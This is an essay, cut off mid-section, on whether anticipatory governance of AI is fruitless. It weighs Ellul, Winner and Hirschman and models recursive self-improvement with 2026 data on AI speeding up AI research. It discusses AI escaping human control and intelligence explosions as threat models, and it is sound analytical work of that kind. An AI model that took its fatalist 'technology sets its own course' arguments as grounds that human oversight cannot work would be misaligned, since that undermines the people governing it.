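# Whether anticipatory governance of AI is fruitless: arguments from the philosophy of technology

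## Anticipatory governance and the claim that it is fruitless

In anticipatory governance, governments, researchers and members of the public imagine several directions a new technology might take, and act on what they imagine while they can still change the technology. The approach developed in the 2000s around nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Governments have since extended it to artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology and other new fields.

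Some philosophers of technology have given reasons to think anticipatory governance must fail. They argue variously that technology follows its own course, that people learn what a technology does only when they can no longer change it, or that the urge to manage technology is itself part of the trouble. AI seems to make these problems worse because AI systems now help build better AI systems, which may leave less time and room to intervene.

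### What the term means

The standard definition comes from David Guston, a political scientist who led the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, describes an ability, spread across society, to take in many kinds of information and use it to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The quoted phrase implies that people can steer a technology only for a limited time.

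The ability has three parts. Foresight produces several plausible futures for people to debate. Guston's centre wrote short scenes of life with nanotechnology, had laboratory researchers remove the technical mistakes, and gave the scenes to classrooms. Engagement brings in the public. In spring 2008 the centre ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum at six sites across the United States, where lay people deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Integration has social scientists and humanities scholars work alongside the scientists. One project trained ten doctoral students and coordinated twenty studies inside laboratories on three continents. Guston thinks each part works only in combination with the others, since citizens need futures to deliberate about and scientists need to hear what the citizens made of them. He calls combining them "ensemble-ization".

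Guston reports that a team building a tabletop device to detect disease before symptoms appear changed the focus of its research after a scenario workshop, and that the laboratory studies altered how some scientists worked. These are the centre's findings about its own projects, and they concern single laboratories. They are decent evidence that foresight can affect what a scientist does next, but almost no evidence that it can affect where a whole technology ends up.

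Anticipatory governance is different from forecasting, though Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, complain that computer scientists confuse the two. They imagine the US Department of Veterans Affairs giving veterans a chatbot to use while they wait to see a counsellor. Prediction would involve estimating what the chatbot is likely to get wrong. Anticipation would also involve asking whether heavy use of the chatbot could give the department a reason to cut its in-person services, and pressing for a commitment before the launch not to cut them. If the services are never cut, the anticipation has succeeded, even though a forecast of the cut would have been false.

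A harm that somebody prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen, so the successes of anticipatory governance are hard to count. Katzman and colleagues want evaluators to judge the process instead, by asking how people did their foresight and whether they acted on it. That seems fine for improving engineers' habits, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the process achieves much.

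Precaution also differs from anticipatory governance. Under a precautionary rule, a government holds a technology back when serious harm is plausible, even if it is unproven. Guston places anticipatory governance between two extremes that he calls "doing" and "banning". For "doing" he quotes a slogan of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair: "Science finds, genius invents, industry applies, man adapts." For "banning" he has in mind the calls for a moratorium on nanotechnology research. The options between these extremes include licences, liability, treaties, testing regimes, codes of conduct and public protest. Anticipation may still end in a refusal to build, and Katzman and colleagues say developers should consider stopping when they cannot reduce a risk enough. But refusal is one possible result of anticipation, whereas a precautionary rule starts close to refusal.

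Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely consequences, traditionally by experts who report to a legislature. Guston's centre practised a version it called real-time technology assessment, mining publication and patent data and surveying scientists and the public while the research was still going on. Anticipatory governance goes further than assessment by using the findings, and a society could have excellent assessments without being able to act on them.

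### From nanotechnology to AI

The American programme began in 2003, when Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology R&D Act. The Act required research on the societal side of nanotechnology, the integration of societal concerns into laboratory work, and regular public input. The National Science Foundation planned to fund one centre with about $13 million but then divided the money between two, and Guston's centre at Arizona State received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010. With the smaller budget, the centre dropped two of its four planned research themes, one on equity and the other on environmental health and safety.

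In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston answers three complaints: that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that anticipatory governance shares the hubris of the science it accompanies. The complaint about hubris applies very well to AI, but the one about public ignorance applies poorly because people use AI every day.

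By the 2020s the idea had reached the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body through which mostly rich democracies compare and coordinate policy. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) has five elements. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, went through existing AI policy and matched initiatives to each of them. One example per element gives the flavour:

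| Element | An example from AI |
|---|---|
| Guiding values | The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in May 2024 |
| Strategic intelligence | The AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find and classify press reports of harm from AI |
| Stakeholder engagement | Public consultations on how to classify AI systems by their possible effects |
| Agile regulation | Norway's regulatory sandbox, where the data protection authority has worked with AI projects that use personal data since 2020 |
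| International co-operation | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 on the safety of advanced AI, with 28 signatory countries |

The framework is still in use. According to the legal commentators Bergeson and Hutton, the OECD applied the same five elements to synthetic biology in May 2026.

Little on the list depends on seeing far ahead. Foresight in the strict sense is part of strategic intelligence, under which an OECD expert group has listed 21 possible future benefits of AI, 38 possible risks and 66 possible policy responses. One of the risks it ranked as a priority is that governing institutions will fail to keep up with AI. The Incidents Monitor mostly records past events, and only those the media reported. A sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time so that firms can test a product under supervision, is a way to learn by trial. Elsewhere the OECD distinguishes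 adaptation, which copes with surprises in a familiar world, from anticipation, which prepares for an unfamiliar one and tries to shape it. Its framework for governing technology contains both. So even a very good argument that nobody can foresee the effects of AI would undermine only part of the framework, and the Norwegian regulator could still learn from its sandbox.

An argument that technology develops independently of human choices would do much more damage to the case for anticipatory governance. The OECD builds its framework on the premise that policy choices can shape better outcomes "even as technology seems more and more autonomous". It doesn't defend this premise, which is normal for a policy document, so the philosophical question remains unresolved.

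### Four ways to be fruitless

People who call the governance of AI fruitless may be making any of several claims, and evidence against one often doesn't count against the others.

Critics who call anticipatory governance fruitless may mean that nobody can know the future of AI. Guston and the OECD agree that nobody can predict it, and the OECD says that foresight does not aim to "get the future right". To challenge them, the critics need the stronger claim that the future will lie outside the whole range of futures people thought to consider. The OECD concedes that generative AI took many by surprise.

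Those who call anticipatory governance fruitless may mean that somebody could know what is coming, but nobody is in a position to act on it. Guston comes close to admitting this about his own work. His centre showed that a national citizens' forum was feasible, but he could not say who would hold one to influence policy directly, and the funding programme behind his centre was about to end. Katzman and colleagues find a similar worry among individual computer scientists, who often believe that harms will follow whatever design choices they make. They add that firms under competitive pressure have little reason to pay for careful anticipation. But this is a claim about institutions, which can change. Guston's precedent is the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which gave American universities a financial reason to commercialise their research, even though their academic cultures had shown little desire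 to do so.

Or they may mean that people do act, and nothing that matters changes. Or, worse, that people act and the action backfires.

The economist Albert Hirschman named those last two claims in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which sorts the standard objections to reform since the French Revolution into three theses. The reforms under attack were the rights of man, then the wider franchise, and later the welfare state. The futility thesis is that an attempt at change alters only the surface of society and leaves its deep structures as they were. The French journalist Alphonse Karr gave this thesis its classic form, "the more things change, the more they stay the same." The perversity thesis is that the attempt moves society in the opposite direction to the one intended. The jeopardy thesis is that the reform may well work, but would sacrifice some earlier and more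 precious achievement.

Jeopardy arguments are common in debates about AI. A critic may say that licensing AI developers would endanger free speech or competition. Even if the critic is right, this does not show that governance is fruitless, because licensing can endanger free speech or competition only if it has some effect.

Hirschman also noticed that futility and perversity are awkward to claim together, because a reform that has no effect can hardly have a harmful one. He thought this was why the two arguments usually came from different critics.

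Hirschman was studying rhetoric, so none of this shows that either thesis is false. A stock argument can still be sound. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein grants that evidence sometimes supports all three theses, but finds that people often assert them without any. The arguments are also not confined to one political side. In a later reflection on his work, published in The American Prospect, Hirschman describes a progressive counterpart to the futility thesis, the claim that a policy deserves support because history is moving in its direction. Both versions appear in discussions of AI. Some people say that superhuman AI is coming whatever anyone does and despair of it, while others say the same thing and urge everyone to join in.

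### Strong and weak futility

The claim that AI governance is futile has two versions. *Strong futility* is the claim that no act of governance can change the outcome of AI development in any way that matters. *Weak futility* is the claim that governance based on foresight usually fails, though other kinds may work.

One clear counterexample would refute strong futility, but the phrase "in any way that matters" makes it hard to agree on what counts as one. Suppose a law delays a dangerous system by two years. A believer in strong futility can reply that the system came anyway, so the delay did not matter. Someone who gives that reply to every example is no longer making a claim about the world. The remedy is to decide which features of the outcome matter, such as how dangerous the systems are when they arrive or who controls them, before examining the cases.

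Weak futility is the claim that anticipatory governance usually fails, but there is little track record to judge it by. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, note that applications to self-driving cars, solar geoengineering and carbon sequestration were one-off exercises in public engagement that never set up a full system of anticipatory governance. They also distinguish three aims behind such efforts: reducing risk, letting more people help to create the future, and exposing the visions of the future that already drive a technology. A claim that anticipatory governance usually fails needs to specify the aim, because a public forum could do nothing to reduce risk and still show people that a vision of, for instance, nuclear plants without human operators reflects somebody's preference rather than an inevitable result of engineering.

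### The argument in five premises

The general case against anticipatory governance of AI is a composite. Its parts come from thinkers who were not writing about AI that does AI research, and put together they run like this:

1. AI development is self-augmenting: AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which help to produce better ones still.
2. A self-augmenting process takes its own course, whatever anyone decides.
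3. Nobody can foresee the effects of such a process.
4. By the time people see the effects, it is too late to change the process.
5. Managing the process deepens the problem that the managers set out to solve.

Therefore anticipatory governance of AI is fruitless.

Premises 2 to 5 lead to the conclusion by three separate routes, so refuting one premise would not be enough to save anticipatory governance. Premise 1, which adapts the French thinker Jacques Ellul's account of how techniques lead to further techniques, describes AI development and proves nothing about governance by itself. An epidemic is also self-augmenting, since each case causes more cases, yet quarantine still works.

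Premise 2 is sufficient by itself, and it is the only route to strong futility. If AI development takes its own course whatever anyone decides, even perfect knowledge of that course would not help anyone change it, just as predicting an eclipse to the second does not help astronomers postpone it.

The argument needs both premise 3 and premise 4. If premise 4 is false, people can wait for effects they failed to foresee and then correct them, and if premise 3 is false, they can act early on what they foresee. If both premises are true, people can change a technology early on, but by the time they know its effects they no longer can. This is the Collingridge dilemma. Even then, strong futility does not follow, because a government that acts early and blindly may change the outcome a great deal. It just cannot know whether the change is for the better, so the argument supports weak futility at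 most. Hirschman's retrospective essay also contains a partial reply. He writes that people cannot foresee all the trouble a reform will cause, but neither can they foresee the remedies they will devise when the trouble comes. This is a fair reply to pessimism based on premise 3, but it helps only if the remedies arrive in time, which premise 4 denies.

Premise 5, which draws most deeply on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, supports a charge of perversity. On this view, managers' skill at steering would itself be the problem, even if they foresaw everything, so the charge does not depend on their being ignorant or acting too late.

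Rejecting the conclusion therefore requires rejecting premise 2, premise 5, and at least one of premises 3 and 4. A historical case in which governments halted a dangerous technology counts against premise 2 but does not address Heidegger's worry. Better forecasting of AI progress weakens premise 3, though it would not help anyone govern a process that nobody can steer.

The independence of the routes is also a problem for those who call governance fruitless, because some of the premises are in tension. Premise 4, that it is now too late to change a technology, suggests that change was once possible, which premise 2 rules out. And if AI takes its own course regardless, as premise 2 holds, it is hard to see how managing it could make matters worse, as premise 5 holds. A pessimist can coherently reply that premise 2 is about the path the machines take, while premise 5 is about what happens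 to the people who manage them, but then "fruitless" means different things on different routes. The five premises work better as fallback positions than as a single view of technology, and each needs its own evidence.

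## Self-augmentation in technology and in AI research

The claim that AI development is self-augmenting uses a term from the sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose book *The Technological Society* came out in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. Ellul wrote about factories, offices, armies and police forces. Much of his account fits how people build AI, but it doesn't cover what is new about AI research, where AI systems have begun to do some of the researchers' work.

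### Ellul's technique and its two laws

For Ellul, a technique is any operation that follows a set method to reach a set end. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, gives the example of using a flint to make a spark. Modern technique is the whole body of methods, in every field of life, that people have worked out by reasoning and adopted for their efficiency. Machines are its most obvious part, but *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, lists three others: economic methods such as planning, methods of organisation such as army logistics, and methods for working on people themselves, such as medicine, teaching and propaganda. A procedure for training a language model and the hiring process at the company that trains it are both techniques in this sense.

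Ellul thought that before the modern period, techniques were few and local, and changed slowly enough for people to fit them into their existing way of life. He gives modern technique eight characteristics. It is rational and artificial, which he thought too familiar to need discussion. It is automatic, because once people have measured which method is most efficient, they adopt it, and no real choice remains. It is self-augmenting. Its parts form a single whole, so a society cannot keep the good uses and discard the bad. Each technique makes others necessary, as mass production did with new methods of selling and city planning. It spreads to every country and every area of life. It is autonomous, meaning that it is not subject to any outside political, economic or moral authority, which is a far stronger claim than self-augmentation.

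Self-augmentation depends on many people making small contributions. In every organisation somebody is trying to make a procedure or a machine slightly more efficient, and technique advances through what Ellul calls the "accretion of manifold minute details", without anyone directing the whole. As evidence, Ellul points out that inventors in different parts of the world often arrive at the same thing at the same time, which suggests that the existing state of technique mattered more than anyone's genius. This is a good argument that no single inventor matters much, but it does little to show that whoever funds all of them is unimportant.

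Techniques also lead to other techniques. Some provide methods that others can use, as when operational research, a mathematical way of planning military operations, spread from the armed forces to businesses and government departments. Some create problems that people then use more technology to solve. The car brought sprawl, pollution, accidents and congestion, and governments responded to the congestion by building motorways, which often led to more of it.

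Ellul draws two laws from this. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, because an advance in one field sets off advances in others. He makes an exception for collapse, after which a successor society may lose some of the old methods. The second is that technical progress grows geometrically, because having more techniques gives people more ways to combine them. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190.

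This arithmetic makes the law of geometric growth look more secure than it is. Most pairs are useless, and somebody has to find the few that work. Ellul allowed that particular fields stall from time to time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required an ever larger research effort. So growth of the kind Ellul described did happen, but societies had to keep adding researchers to get it. Irreversibility also implies less than it may seem to, because progress that cannot be undone still needs people to continue it.

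Ellul's readers disagree about how much financial incentives matter. Heystee takes literally his claim that the previous state of technique alone determines the next, and infers that AI grew out of technical problems, such as the need to process ever more data, rather than out of curiosity or financial incentives. This is hard to reconcile with Cunningham and colleagues' observation that the industry's research budgets come largely from investors' expectations. *Technique and Control* is more cautious, observing that Ellul plays down the role of capital but still describes owners holding back new machines until the old ones have paid for themselves. Ellul's own account of self-augmentation therefore includes people who slow it down.

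### From techniques to AI researchers

In *Posthuman Life*, the philosopher David Roden later gave a simpler definition of self-augmentation, as a tendency of techniques to multiply the development of other techniques, in neighbouring fields or quite separate ones. For example, engineers designed graphics chips for video games, but the chips turned out to suit the training of neural networks, which then helped biologists work out the shapes of proteins. Roden's definition includes neither of Ellul's laws. A tendency can weaken or stop, and techniques can multiply each other's development without growing at any particular rate.

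In both Ellul's account and Roden's, it is people who combine technologies. Better chips made AI researchers more productive but did not increase their number. Training a researcher takes many years, which has always limited how quickly one advance could lead to the next. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The supply of researchers can then grow as fast as the software improves, or as fast as a company can buy chips to run it on.

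People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" loosely. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI models to the improvement of AI models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no people. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can build their own successors. Nobody at Anthropic disputes that the weakest kind of feedback already exists.

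Cunningham and colleagues ask whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even without more human researchers or computing power. A simple model shows why full automation of research would not guarantee one, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

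### A model of the feedback

The economist Charles Jones proposed the basic equation in 1995 for research in general, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

dS/dt = c · S^(1−β) · R^λ

S is the quality of AI software, which researchers can measure by how little computing the software needs to reach a given result, and dS/dt is the speed at which S improves. R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. At a lower λ, doubling the effort adds less because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

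Suppose a human team of constant size does the research. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, c · R^λ · S^(−β). If β is above zero, this rate falls as S rises, so the team's progress slows. Economists found this pattern in other industries.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to the quality of the software. With suitable units, R equals S, so the equation becomes dS/dt = c · S^(1+λ−β), and the growth rate becomes c · S^(λ−β). Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio λ/β, which researchers call r. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If r equals 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as the software improves, even though AI is doing all the research.

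Take β = 1, so that r equals λ, and suppose the first doubling of software quality takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before it. At λ = 1.2 that factor is about 0.87, and at λ = 0.8 it is about 1.15. Over ten doublings, which improve the software about a thousandfold, the difference becomes large:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
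|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 121 months |

Even in the slowest case, software becomes a thousand times better in about ten years, which is fast enough to concern a regulator. The three cases also differ little at first. After one year, software quality has risen 4.5-fold at r = 1.2, fourfold at r = 1 and 3.7-fold at r = 0.8, and nobody could detect these differences with current measurements.

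*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* reaches a similar conclusion using a reproduction number, like the one in epidemiology, that measures the strength of the feedback against the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be very fast while the number stays below 1, if the researchers were very productive to begin with.

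### Why the model reaches infinity

At r = 1.2, the successive doubling times are 6 months, 5.2 months, 4.5 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only about 46 months in total. Taken literally, this means the software would become infinitely good in under four years.

This is an artefact of assuming that λ, β and c never change. By the fortieth doubling, software quality in the model doubles in about 20 hours, and the model leaves out the time that experiments and training runs take. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback to change, and think a "growth spurt" that later fades is likely. Some improvements have a ceiling. For example, a program that runs at half its maximum efficiency can improve at most twofold. Others affect only part of a larger process. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve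 only one. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, the total would only halve.

Other limits come from outside the software. AI agents may lack the judgement to choose good research questions, in which case human researchers would remain the bottleneck. Good data may run short. Economists most often discuss the limit of *compute*, the computing power that researchers use to train models and test ideas. Even a million AI researchers might achieve little without chips to test their ideas on. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took only about 10%.

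Whether limited computing power would stop AI from accelerating its own development depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but the two versions of its model give conflicting answers. AI's contribution may also taper off for a simpler reason. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit in an apple harvest. The robot helps a lot early on, but much less once only the high branches have apples left.

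### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the years when people did nearly all the work. If software quality and research effort both grew steadily, the equation implies that r equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both roughly tripled every year, which puts r at 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

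That result depends heavily on which estimate of software progress is used. They list other estimates of how fast AI software has improved, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all training methods together. Dividing these rates by the same growth in effort puts r anywhere between about 0.4 and 2.1. They also cite a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought as evidence that past software progress was not self-sustaining without some further feedback. In the equation, this means β is above zero, so progress accelerates only if AI supplies more and more of the research effort.

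The simple model assumes that research effort already rises in step with the quality of AI software. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with estimates. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

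Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 index points that Claude models had gained since February 2025 and calculated a productivity gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think fourfold is probably an overestimate, but also that the gain per point is rising.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions in both directions. If r were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point, below even the lower threshold. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says that it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which seems right. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers the AI companies would have to publish to settle the question,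 such as how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

The companies have begun to publish some of these numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that its researchers handed to its AI agents. In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely with the kind of work, and the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026).

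These figures show that AI contributes to AI research and that its contribution is growing quickly, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes. If a project consisted entirely of such tasks, done one after another, and agents finished 46% of them instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed, it would go about 1.85 times as fast. Real projects also involve longer tasks, waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise since March may come from their learning what agents are good at.

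Other measures of how much AI helps vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their own gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic found that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a bad measure of discoveries.

OpenAI also published a more direct measure of progress. Companies first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to encourage AI companies to adopt shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent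 acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year.

A sevenfold jump would fit runaway feedback, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the web forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president described the model it completed around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas, and used computing power that was already available. The curve would then show a company catching up, and the steep part should level off. gw considers this the default hypothesis, and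 a few recent points on a single company's curve are not enough evidence to reject it.

Pretraining loss also approximates S poorly. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. That omission can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The new data show the opposite mismatch, because loss breaks from its trend while broad capability indexes do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

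The strongest evidence for the feedback comes from Anthropic. The company has a safety threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it reaches when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR studied the company's research with unusual access to internal information. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the study, interprets METR's report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said only that it might do so imminently.

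If Cotra is right, AI has doubled the pace of progress at a leading company, which is good evidence that AI development is self-augmenting. But it doesn't show whether r is above 1, because AI could double the speed of research once, as a better microscope might, without speeding it up further. Cotra extrapolates to superintelligence within a year only "if acceleration compounds".

### Self-augmenting and uncontrollable

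People can sometimes control a process that feeds itself, as they do when they use quarantine to contain an epidemic. In a nuclear reactor, each fission releases neutrons that cause more fissions, but operators keep the power steady with rods that absorb neutrons. The operators and their machinery have time to respond because some of the neutrons, under 1%, come out seconds late. Whether people can control a feedback process depends on how long each round takes and whether someone controls an input it needs.

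AI research needs chips, electricity and money, all of which come from outside the software. In the growth model, anything that halves c makes every doubling take twice as long, whatever the value of r. At r = 1.2, the 46 months become about 93. Compute is the most obvious input to restrict. Many improvements in AI software help mainly in very large training runs, so without more chips, even a large number of new ideas might yield only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

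A limit on chips would slow AI research a great deal if researchers need many experiments for each advance, but much less if they can replace experiments with thought. Whitfill and Wu could not settle which is the case. The more someone expects compute bottlenecks to prevent an intelligence explosion, the better they should expect limits on compute to work.

Some of the people closest to the research want other ways to slow AI development. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits for pretraining loss and not go past each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to help develop shared measures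 but sees drawbacks in relying on loss. A company that has reached its limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find better training methods. Limits on loss would therefore not stop all progress, but they could still slow it.

A pessimist who argues from self-augmentation that AI development takes its own course has to explain why nobody will intervene to control it, or why intervening would make no difference. Ellul's explanation is that technique is autonomous.

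## The argument that technology sets its own course

Ellul called technique autonomous in two senses. In the practical sense, neither politics nor the economy decides how techniques develop, and new techniques reshape both. In the moral sense, people come to judge a method only by whether it works, and dismiss ethical or religious objections as irrelevant. Strong futility depends on the practical claim.

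Ellul hardly argues for autonomy separately. As Heystee notes, he takes it to follow from the other characteristics of modern technique. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. For any task, people can measure which of the available methods is most efficient.
2. Once they have measured it, they adopt it, and anyone who declines loses out to those who accept.
3. The methods available at each stage depend on the methods people already had, and not on what anyone wants.
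4. People's aims cannot change this course, because people adjust their aims to suit their methods.

Therefore technology takes its own course, whatever anyone decides.

Heystee compares choosing between two measured methods to deciding whether 4 is greater than 3. Armies with better methods win wars and factories with better methods make more goods, so most people are pleased with the results. Those who choose an inefficient way of life end up on the margins, where they have little influence.

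According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, Ellul thought that technique as a whole had escaped human control, even if people could still govern particular technologies. AI is a particular technology, though an unusually broad one, so someone could accept this view and still expect a law on AI to work. To rule that out, a pessimist also needs Ellul's claim that techniques form an inseparable whole.

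The priest and literary scholar Walter Ong complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Heystee's defence is that Ellul doesn't mean it literally, since techniques exist only where people or their machines carry them out. That seems right, but then anyone who makes the argument has to explain why all those people keep carrying them out.

### Drift and reverse adaptation

The fourth step comes mainly from *Autonomous Technology*, by the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977). In this step, which he called reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. A school does this when it comes to value whatever its tests can measure.

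Winner doubted that technology obeys fixed laws, however. He preferred the term technological drift, in which many innovations move in different directions "toward highly uncertain destinations". One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips. Herders soon bought their own, because the machines let them do the annual roundup in a single operation. They stopped spending the winter close to their animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases put too much strain on pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, so many families had to sell their reindeer and give up herding. Families in the community had been nearly equal, but very quickly some were much better off than others.

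The herders chose the snowmobile without choosing these consequences. Winner concludes that much of what looks like choosing a technology is adapting to conditions that earlier choices created. The case is good evidence that people fail to foresee consequences, but much weaker evidence that technology is autonomous, because nothing in it suggests that the herders could not have limited snowmobile use if they had known what would follow.

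Winner quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought determinism was a problem of a period when "agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". On this view, people can reduce the problem by building better agencies. Winner doubted that more research and a few new interest groups would be enough, but his doubt supports only weak futility.

### Heystee on technology that is already out of control

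Heystee uses Ellul to criticise people who worry that AI might one day escape human control. He targets the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He thinks they make three mistakes. They look for a particular machine that might go rogue, when the drive for efficiency runs through all of society and cannot be switched off. They assume that people can still redirect AI development. They also expect the loss of control to come in the future, when he thinks it has already happened.

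Heystee calls something "out of control" when it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. He avoids the word "rogue" because most people have learned from their education to want what technique offers, so they are not fighting it.

This argument shows less than the definition requires, because a society organised around efficiency may still serve human interests, as an efficient vaccination campaign does. Heystee could reply that the technological society has also shaped what people think their interests are. But if he treats contented people as shaped by technique and discontented people as marginal exceptions, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the thesis. In a footnote, he mentions Ellul's concession that society's direction might change if enough individuals took a stand. Heystee's closing call to address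 the problem urgently makes sense only if that concession is correct.

Heystee has a point about where people look for danger. A company could build a perfectly obedient AI system and still feel that its rivals had left it no choice about when to release the system.

### The AI version of the argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reach a similar conclusion without Ellul's gloom. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They write that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now.

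Barnett and colleagues first cite simultaneous inventions as evidence. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle reportedly ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

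Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

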